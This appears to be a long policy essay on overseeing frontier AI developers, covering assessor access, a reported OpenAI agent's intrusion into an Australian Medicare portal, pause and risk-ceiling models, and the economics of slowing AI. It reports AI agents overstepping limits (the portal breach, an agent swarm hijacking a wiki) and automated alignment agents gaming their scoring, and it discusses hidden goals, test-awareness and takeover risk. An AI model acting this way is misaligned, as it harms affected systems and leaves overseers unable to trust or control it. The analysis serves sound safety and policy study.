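OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed and for publication to be delayed. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce is under a tighter restriction and may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it takes no payment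 for the work. Both groups may tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

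The bank comparison is also weak because a bank examiner's authority comes from the law, while METR's comes from an agreement with the company it examines. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can therefore revoke any authority METR has, and adds that some METR staff have close social ties to AI company employees, which METR acknowledges. Gyges is right about authority but goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to sabotage oversight, because METR's November report led to new calls for regulation of recursive self-improvement.

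### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public about two weeks later.

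The known damage was small. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached non-public files, but neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had reached personal records. However, Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were potentially compromised. During those 84 days, OpenAI gave Australian officials no warning to check any of them.

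Another disclosure also came late. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it.

No one appears to have had the power to make OpenAI report the intrusion sooner. Australia's breach-reporting rules mostly place the duty on the organisation that holds the data or runs the system. That was Services Australia, which could not report an intrusion it did not know about. The British and American institutes had no power to demand a report, and the US order's framework did not yet exist in June.

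California's law was the closest fit, since OpenAI has its headquarters there and the 15-day deadline was already in force. But to count as a critical safety incident under that law, an event must mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. The law also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in at a statistics portal probably meets none of these conditions. Even if it did, the report would have gone to emergency officials in California, not to Canberra.

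It is also unclear whether the EU's rules would have applied. OpenAI has signed the AI Act's code of practice, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But OpenAI could argue that this breach was not serious, or that the Act does not cover a research model that is not yet on the market. Either way, the Commission could not have imposed a fine in June. The Californian and European deadlines both run from the day the developer learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report.

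Embedded evaluators might have noticed the breach, but none had started work at OpenAI. Under Transluce's current terms, a finding about an internal-only model would go to the board's committee and not the public. So it seems nobody outside OpenAI had a clear right to be told earlier.

On 10 November, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and announced a regulator that would enforce legal standards on every frontier company operating in the country, as Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026) reports. Under the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government would only "consider" mandatory reporting, though some headlines described it as settled. The review also calls for options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which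 could make a company liable for an intrusion it never intended. New laws would start in 2027 at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026).

Faster notice from companies would solve only part of the problem. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on officials' emails and texts about the breach and found delays in Canberra as well.

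In the table below, "stop" means a legal order to halt training, internal use or sale.

| Body | Look | Publish | Fine | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | If the developer agrees | Yes, within its agreements | No | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | If the developer agrees | Yes, within its agreements | No | No |
| International network of institutes | Only through its members | Joint test results | No | No |
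| UN scientific panel | No | Yearly summaries of research | No | No |
| EU AI Office and Commission | Yes, by law | Yes, except trade secrets | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Sale in the EU only |
| California | Reports that developers must file | Anonymised summaries | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, before public release | List of registered services | Yes | Public services in China only |
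| METR at Anthropic | Yes, by agreement | Yes, after redactions | No | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within an agreed scope | Yes, after redactions and possible delay | No | No |
| Planned Australian regulator | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Yes, as announced | Not yet settled |

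## How much safety would extra time buy?

The safety gained from a delay depends on whether people use the time to learn how to align the next model, or how to detect and contain a dangerous one, and on whether what they learn still works on later models. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety progress takes time, and that a developer that doesn't have enough of it at one stage will build something unsafe at the next. This remains true even if AI systems do most of the alignment research, because they need time too.

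If the research achieves little, however, slowing down can raise the risk.

### Two sources of danger

Keeping a model in use is dangerous because every month gives it more chances to act against its developer's intentions. Economists who model the problem call this state hazard. Advancing to a stronger model is also dangerous, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. They call this step hazard. It grows with progress, and in the simplest view it is the same whether the advance takes a month or a year. A hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

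Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer builds three models, each stronger than the last, and uses each for six months. Each month of use adds 0.5% to the total hazard, and each advance adds 4%. Over 18 months, use contributes 9% and the advances contribute 12%, for a total of 21%. The chance of catastrophe is slightly lower, at 19%, because a catastrophe can happen only once (1 − e<sup>−0.21</sup>).

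Suppose the developer takes twice as long and learns nothing useful. Use of the AI then contributes 18% and the advances still contribute 12%, for a total of 30%, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 26%. If safety research instead halves every hazard, the total falls to 15% and the chance of catastrophe to 14%. The same delay can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on what the research achieves.

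A pause in development removes the danger of advancing further for as long as it lasts, but not the danger from the existing model, which stays in use. The oversight body would have to order the developer to withdraw that model to remove that danger too.

### Rules for slowing a developer

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out four rules the US government could impose, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to enforce.

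A **pause** is the simplest option. The government could order developers to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which would leave none for training. An inspector would have to confirm that no chips were training or improving a model. Companies could still prepare training data in advance, and their engineers could find more efficient ways to run existing models. Any safety research that needs compute would stop, so much of the time gained would be wasted. The government could instead let developers use the compute freed from training for safety research, but an inspector would also have to distinguish that work from capability research, which would be difficult because many projects are both.

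**Minimum compute shares** let progress continue more slowly. In the AI Futures Project's example, a developer must use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. Inspectors would need to see how the company used its chips, confirm that the customers were really outsiders, and check that the company was not training on their data. For the safety share, the group would rather require companies to publish the work than have inspectors classify it. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then pay for it alone but share the results with its rivals. However, companies would probably keep their most valuable code out of experiments they had to publish, which could make the research less relevant to frontier models. The group would therefore start with a minimum safety share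 of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked.

Under a **lag**, a company may use only older models for its own AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The 60-to-90-day waiting period in Amodei's second essay on pacing is a shorter version. An inspector would have to know which model did each piece of work and decide whether the work counted as AI research. The rule has the greatest effect when AI is speeding up its own development. It also delays when a new model could sabotage that research or shape its successor to its own goals.

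A **risk ceiling** is a legal limit on the hazard that a developer may create, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Nobody can measure this hazard directly, so inspectors would have to estimate it. The AI Futures Project proposes giving several independent assessors an employee's access to each company and averaging their estimates of the risk over a coming period. A risk ceiling is the only one of the four rules that targets danger instead of speed. A company could comply by choosing a safer but less efficient design, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. The rule is also the easiest of the four to abuse, because companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could press for higher ones to punish a company it disliked.

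Even the 1% limit would be very loose by the standards of other industries. The Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### A model of the risk ceiling

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines whether a regulator could guarantee both that the hazard never exceeds a ceiling and that no new level of capability arrives more than a year late. A longer delay might let a rival overtake.

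The model covers a "takeoff period". It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, a developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. Its compute doubles every six months, and by the end stronger models make capability research ten times faster for the same compute. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers both kinds of danger for every later model:

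hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e<sup>−S</sup>

Each addition of about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

The main inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain and gives the figures "for the sake of example". On these figures, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, which good regulation might reduce to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan assumes that a year's pause would achieve the same reduction. From this, Gan calculates that each month of safety research at the usual 5% share must remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

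Nobody observed that figure. The idea that an extra year can make AI much safer is partly an assumption of the model, and the useful results show how much depends on that assumption.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month from use alone, so a catastrophe would happen after about 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three frontier companies together, or about 1.6% each. The model's hazard is 57 times the combined ceiling, so research has to halve it about 5.8 times. If the developer puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. Twenty times the usual compute makes the research only 2.7 times as fast, because returns diminish. The whole task takes about 17 months, which is within the 30-month limit (18 months of development at full speed plus 12 months of permitted delay).

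There is therefore enough time if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is half as productive, each halving takes nearly six months and the task takes 34 months, so no rule can satisfy both promises. There is enough time only if research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

Passing this test doesn't prove that a workable policy exists, because the sum leaves no compute for building models. Gan therefore designs a policy that includes both safety research and model building. The developer does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path exactly a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so the capability research that would have taken half of its compute on the original schedule takes only an eighth, and the other seven eighths go to safety research.

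If safety research is as productive as assumed, this policy leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Both promises hold as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe under the policy is 8%.

Customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received from AI services over five years, and would get nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is this small only because the services are worth so much more towards the end. If the takeoff period took 36 months at full speed, the loss would be 43%. A regulator who could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed could choose a milder version, with 7.5 months of safety research at the start. This would reduce five-year value by 4.1% and also leave an 8% risk.

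Estimates much lower than 75% are common. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. These cover different periods and outcomes, so they are only a rough guide. When Gan reruns the model from 25%, 10% and 5%, the 57% and 69% thresholds do not change, because the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk. But if every hazard shrinks in proportion, the policy that cuts a 75% risk to 8% would cut a 5% risk to about 0.3%. Customers would give up the same services for a risk reduction of less than five percentage points instead of 67.

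### What the developer does with the time

A ceiling on the hazard guarantees little safety by itself. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for the full 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The policy above does much better because it builds up knowledge early and keeps the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time.

Gan also compares simpler rules, setting each so that no milestone arrives more than a year late. In both columns, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%.

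| Rule | Longest delay | Chance of catastrophe with safety research as productive as assumed | With safety research a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for safety research and customers | 12 months | 16% | 60% |
| Pause, with freed compute used for safety research | 12 months | 20% | 54% |
| Minimum safety share only, taken from customers | None | 46% | 68% |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12 months | 63% | 69% |
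| Risk ceiling, met by slowing down only when necessary | 12 months | 65% | Over 99% |
| Lag on models used for AI research | 12 months | 68% | 87% |

The most successful rules move compute into safety research early. The lag and the ceiling cause most of their delay late in the period, when the models already in use are dangerous. If safety research is weak, the developer spends many months with a dangerous model while learning little. In that case, a ceiling loose enough to cause only a year of delay would make catastrophe almost certain.

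The poor result for the ceiling depends on how safety research works, so it does not show that risk ceilings generally perform badly. In a version of the model where research improves with the amount of compute it gets and not just its share, the ceiling does best of all and reduces the risk to about 1%. It might also do better if companies met it by adding safety compute early rather than by slowing down at the last moment. Minimum shares and a pause spent on safety research each reduce the risk by at least 15 percentage points in all ten versions that Gan tries. But if safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the risk by 5 points and the lag raises it by 17.

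The minimum safety share in the table needs no delay because its compute comes from customers. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan examines whether customers or capability research should give up compute for safety. In the main case, customers give up 11.5% of their services during the takeoff period, about two months' worth, and the developer spends more of the freed compute early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with the lower starting figure. Allowing cuts to capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point for the same sacrifice.

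In that case, taking compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research, because slowing the research delays the point when its chips can serve customers. The reverse is true if customers can use less than about 64% of the compute once the research is complete, or if the developer was already spending more than 64% of it on capability research. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Not all of that is capability research, but on those figures cutting research seems to sacrifice less.

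On these assumptions, a body could cut a 75% risk by about a third without slowing capability progress. Reducing it to 8% would take the year of delay and far more of the customers' compute.

### How productive is safety research?

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, so nobody can say which column of the table is closer to the truth. The best recent evidence is indirect and comes from experiments in which AI systems do the research.

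Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment from April on whether a weak model could train a stronger one to do better than its teacher. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier work and reached 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

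The agents' best method also closed 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding. Their second-best method worked on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company had tested only one idea at production scale, so the failure is not conclusive either.

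Some agents also tried to game the scoring. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. The problem they had chosen has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

In August, Anthropic tested its agents on ten known alignment failures, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents found improvements for all ten, and their best methods also worked on safety tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the safety of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through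 Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%.

That partly answers the doubt about scale. It also weakens the most pessimistic view, that researchers would achieve little in a year's delay. But a better safety score doesn't necessarily mean a less dangerous model, because one with a rare or hidden goal might do well on every benchmark, particularly if it can tell a test from real use. Anthropic did not check whether the improvements would last through a lot of further reinforcement learning, and a monitor found attempts at cheating in 2.4% of the agents' transcripts.

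Based on these experiments, an oversight body might get more safety from a delay by requiring developers to spend it on independent checks than by requiring more experiments. If agents can generate and try ideas within days, the slow part of safety research may become checking whether the results are real, as Anthropic suggests. More agents could not simply take over the checking, because people would first need a reason to trust them.

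### Is it better to wait for stronger models?

Amodei objected to the 2023 call for a pause on the grounds that researchers could learn too little from the models of the time. The same objection could apply to any early pause. The AI Futures Project also thinks extra time is most useful late in the process, because the AI systems available by then will be better at alignment research. It therefore criticises fixed compute shares, which add most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak.

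Gan tests the objection by moving a 12-month pause, spent partly on safety research, to different points in the takeoff period. If research is equally productive throughout, the best time to pause is at the very beginning, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. This holds even if safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve. Waiting is better only if early findings also become less useful. If productivity triples and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer helps with the final model, the best time to pause is just after the ninth month. Even then, the final risk is 27%, compared with 30% for pausing immediately.

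Waiting too long to pause is the more serious mistake. At full speed, three quarters of the modeled danger falls in the last three months. If research is equally productive throughout and safety gets only its usual share of compute, a pause that starts after about month 16 does more harm than good, because the AI already in use is so dangerous. A regulator would also not know exactly which month it was.

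The objection is stronger against a pause today. Gan's model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering, and the AI Futures Project members' median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think starting aggressive pacing before then would clearly help, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. All of them favour trying moderate measures now, so that the government and companies know how to apply stricter ones later. If safety research became ten times as productive during the period, as capability research does in the model, the case for waiting could be stronger than these results suggest.

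### Compute that accumulates during a pause

Developers keep acquiring chips during a pause unless the rules prevent it. In Gan's model, a developer that pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period has four times as much compute when it resumes. If it then divides its compute as usual, it advances so quickly that it finishes the period only about five months late.

This catching up lowers the modeled risk even when safety research achieves nothing. The year of waiting adds little danger because the first AI is fairly safe, and the developer then spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels of capability. The net effect is a 4.7 percentage point drop in the chance of catastrophe. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises that chance, because the AI in use during the wait is already too dangerous.

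That result holds only if each advance is equally dangerous however quickly it happens, which is doubtful. Developers who rush through several generations in a few weeks have less time to find each model's faults, so each advance is likely to be more dangerous. Gan acknowledges that catching up could add to the risk in that case. Carlsmith worries more broadly that a sudden release of built-up progress could harm a society that has had no time to adapt.

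The AI Futures Project worries most about international agreements, because they could last for years and leave far more compute available for a very fast takeoff if they collapsed. As an extreme remedy, its own plan for such an agreement would make each side's data centres vulnerable to destruction by the other, so that neither could profit from a collapse.

A less drastic answer is to control how the developer uses its compute after the pause. In Gan's year-late policy, the developer resumes at its original pace and uses only an eighth of its compute for capability research. For another 18 months after the pause, the regulator's inspectors would have to check how the developer used its chips, and during that time the developer could go much faster by breaking the rule.

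## What would slower progress cost?

"Slower AI" can mean that developers train stronger models later, that they release finished models later, or that people take longer to adopt existing models. The resulting losses differ a lot. If a law keeps an existing model out of hospitals, patients lose help they could have had today, whereas if developers take an extra year to build the next model, patients lose only what that model would have added.

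Most proposals for an alignment body would mainly slow the growth of frontier capabilities. Under Amodei's waiting period, for example, customers would keep using the current models. The power he proposes to block a release would also hold back finished models. A pause in which developers put all their compute into serving customers might even speed up the spread of AI, because more supply should make it cheaper. The exception is a rule that diverts compute from customers to safety research, as Gan's year-late policy does.

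Productivity would keep rising even if AI models stopped improving, because companies are still learning to use the ones they have. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July 2026 that companies were using only a fraction of what existing models can do. He thinks perhaps a tenth of companies have worked out how to get large gains from AI. Most have not used it on any scale, and some are less productive for now because they have hired people to experiment with it.

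Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and expects much faster change than Furman does, agrees on this point. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he guesses that existing models alone would, over roughly 20 years, transform the economy about as much as the internet did.

### What AI has added so far

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman estimates how much building data centres has raised US GDP. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare what happened with what would have happened if spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above trend by 1.3% of GDP. But he assumes that three quarters of the extra money went on imports, which do not count towards GDP, so the spending raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the rise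 in share prices, which also raises demand, brings the total effect to about 0.6%.

These figures measure the effect of building AI and investing in it, not what people gain by using it. Furman says the signs of higher productivity are "debatable and not large". He told Yicai that AI might have contributed about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Federal Reserve economists similarly conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that productivity growth has picked up, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. They did most of that work in June, and AI has advanced a lot since then. Still, the economic case for speed depends almost entirely on gains that have not happened yet.

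The results in science are more impressive. Carollo and colleagues mention the solution OpenAI announced in 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which biologists use in drug research. A freeze on frontier models in 2024 would presumably have delayed the Navier–Stokes solution. It would not have affected AlphaFold, a specialised system that DeepMind trained years earlier with a tiny fraction of a frontier model's compute. A body that regulates only the largest general-purpose models would not restrict systems like AlphaFold.

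A slowdown could nevertheless do the most harm in research. Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* agreed that faster scientific research was AI's most promising route to higher growth. Original research also depends more on the strongest models than office work does.

### Where stronger models would have to wait

A discovery is only useful once somebody acts on it, and that can take much longer than making the discovery. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they can find security flaws in important software. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. The security company VulnCheck later examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software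 and found that only 217 of the 37,966 findings, about one in 175, were marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Nearly 12,000 findings had been added since September, but only 15 fixes.

The ledger understates the benefit because, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Nobody outside those companies can count these flaws. But open-source software, which often depends on a few volunteers, clearly has a backlog. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. A model that could write repairs the maintainers trusted would be worth much more than one that was better only at finding flaws, which would mostly make the backlog longer.

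Medicine has a similar problem. Suppose an AI system designs a promising heart drug in a week. Researchers still have to give it to patients and wait to see who has a heart attack, which can take years. Whether slower AI progress would delay the treatment depends on whether there is room to start the trial at once. If there is, a drug designed a year later reaches patients a year later, however long the trial takes. If hospitals already have more candidate drugs than they can test, the new one would have had to wait anyway, and designing it later may make no difference.

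The same distinction applies to construction. If designing a building takes 50 hours and putting it up takes another 50, an AI that designs it instantly only doubles the speed. Jones and Tonetti argue more generally that output stays limited by the tasks done by human labour, which improves slowly. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey named energy, chips and the time it takes to build data centres as limits on growth. Planning offices, courts and medical regulators can also cause delays. None of these limits is permanent, since better models might lead to smaller trials or to robots that lay bricks, but until then they reduce what a stronger model can add.

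### A sudden stop and a gradual one

If the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, according to Furman's simulation. That would be unpleasant but far short of a recession. *What If?* warns that the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small effects and does not handle the financial system well. A sudden stop could do the most damage there.

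Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* puts capital spending by the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of about double that for 2026. It says these firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. The Bank of England estimates that the biggest data-centre companies now have more than $4 trillion in debts and commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank expects these companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

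In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. Suppose a government halted frontier training overnight, and investors decided that AI would earn half as much as they had expected. A company with a long lease on a data centre would still owe the rent. It would also pay more to borrow and would cancel orders, hurting chip makers and builders that had taken out loans because they expected that income. Investment funds that had bought AI shares with borrowed money would have to sell other assets, perhaps including government bonds, to repay their loans. Borrowing costs could then rise even for people who had never invested in AI.

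A gradual slowdown that the government announced in advance would avoid some of this, because companies would have time to sign fewer leases, finish what they had started and let old commitments run out. It would do little for share prices, which fall when investors believe the news, not when the rule takes effect. The cost would also depend on whether the rule let companies move chips from training to serving customers. Those chips would still earn money, although less per chip if supply suddenly rose, while idle chips would earn nothing.

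Slowing down later could cost more than slowing down now. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centres could require investment of 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, with debt paying for a growing share. If that happens, a stop in 2030 would put far more of companies' and lenders' money at risk than a stop now.

Some of this loss may occur even without a regulator. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices partly recovered. A crash that would have happened anyway is not a cost of slowing down, even if a new rule triggers it.

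The boom also has costs, which a slowdown would ease. Furman finds that US private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP to 16.1% since 2023–24, and he says higher interest rates hold back industries such as housing. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the New York Federal Reserve, reports that demand from AI has pushed up chip prices and that consumers are now paying more for electronics as a result. Carollo and colleagues say the price rises have been large enough to raise overall US inflation.

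### Would growth still be fast?

The AI Futures Project argues that people would hardly notice a slowdown. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the group's scenario, *AI 2040*, a deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, delays superintelligence until 2040. AI still matches the best human experts in almost every profession by the mid-2030s. Governments then hold its abilities at that level for several years, while companies keep making more copies.

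In this scenario, GDP is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. Kokotajlo reasons that the human workforce grows by a percent or two a year at most, but factories could double the number of chips and robots once or twice a year. AI workers make little difference to the total while they are scarce, but once they do more work than humans, the whole economy grows about as fast as they multiply. Governments in the scenario find this so disruptive that they limit growth to one doubling a year. They do this by capping compute and the number of robots and selling permits, and they pay the proceeds to citizens. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the payment starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035.

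The project recommends the deal without expecting it to happen, but offers these effects as real predictions of what would follow. They need a lot to go right. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) list five things that must all be true before growth can explode:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce, and do not shift their money to things that stay scarce, such as land or human company.
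- Somebody can afford to buy the output, and companies invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself advances explosively.

Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but that 4–5% economic growth is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Plan A's payments to citizens would address one of their doubts by giving people money to spend. The speed of physical construction is a harder problem. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models an economy in which robots and AI have replaced every worker but use today's production methods. Even if the economy reinvests everything, energy output takes roughly four years to double for the first time, because only a small part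 of US industry makes the machines that make other machines. The second doubling takes about half as long. This growth is very fast by historical standards, but it starts much more slowly than in Plan A. Better production methods could close some of the gap.

Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The cost of delay varies just as widely. If AI would raise annual growth from 2% to a higher rate, *g*, and a slowdown postpones this change by one year, output in each later year is lower by the fraction 1 − 1.02/(1 + *g*).

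| Growth once AI speeds it up | Who expects or describes it | Output lost in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | Moll and Imas, as the middle of their baseline | 2.4% |
| 10% | Amodei, at the low end of his range | 7% |
| 15% | Amodei, at the high end | 11% |
| 100% | AI Futures Project, as the limit in Plan A | 49% |

The losses would be smaller if adoption or construction were holding growth back anyway.

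The assumptions behind Plan A's projected wealth therefore also imply that delay would sacrifice a great deal of output. If the economy could double every year, each year of waiting would cut later output by about half, and people would accept that only because the alternative might be a catastrophe. If Moll and Imas are right, a year's delay would sacrifice little output, but nobody should expect Plan A's wealth to make up for it. Kokotajlo's more modest claim, that existing models have years of gains left, is much better supported and does not depend on either forecast.

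### Who would bear the cost

Patients with diseases that only a future model could help cure have the most to lose, because some of them would die waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases an argument about the timing of superintelligence on such deaths, and drug regulators face a similar complaint when an approval takes too long. An alignment body could reduce these deaths by exempting specialised medical systems, but it could do little for patients whose cure depended on a stronger general model.

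Poorer countries have fewer doctors and teachers, so they may gain more than rich ones from cheap AI that can do some of the same work. Slower frontier progress would still leave them with the existing models. Limits on release or exports would be worse for them, because they could be denied tools that people elsewhere already had. They would probably also have little say in the rules. In Plan A, other countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but they have no real vote. Their place in the deal is not strongly guaranteed either, since Astral Codex Ten calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" that the deal does not strictly need.

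Investors would lose money quickly and visibly. By Furman's count, seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared, so the losses would also reach many pension savers. These companies have the means and the motive to lobby against a slowdown.

Governments worry about falling behind, and fast growth gives them more reason to. Astral Codex Ten notes that if the US economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the US would gain a ninefold advantage within ten years. A slowdown that binds both countries need not change their relative positions much. But if growth is that fast, a country that slowed down alone could lose a great deal by giving its rival even a short lead.

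Some workers in construction and chip making would lose their jobs in a slowdown, but it would also postpone the disruption that stronger AI could bring to many others. That disruption is still small. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. In the mildest 2030 scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), AI raises unemployment only slightly.

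Faster progress could be much harder on workers. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a survey that asked economists and AI experts to imagine extremely rapid progress by 2030. They predicted growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, but also about 10 million fewer American jobs and 80% of all wealth held by the richest tenth. Extra years would let some people retrain or retire before their jobs disappeared, and give governments time to set up other sources of income. Plan A relies on governments doing this, because even on its slower path only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37.

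## How long a delay is worth its cost?

If developers launch superintelligence too early, it may kill everyone, but while they wait, some people will die of diseases it could have helped to cure. Several philosophers and economists have measured both losses in the same unit and calculated when further delay would do more harm than good. Their answers range from no delay to many decades. Much of the difference comes from whether they count future generations or only people alive today, and almost as much comes from how fast they assume safety research will progress.

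### Launch now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine permanently gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. About 0.07% of such people die each year, so the average person would live about another 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

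If the chance of failure is *x*, launching gives each person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives 40. Launching gives more expected years whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The limit is so high because 1,400 years is much longer than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

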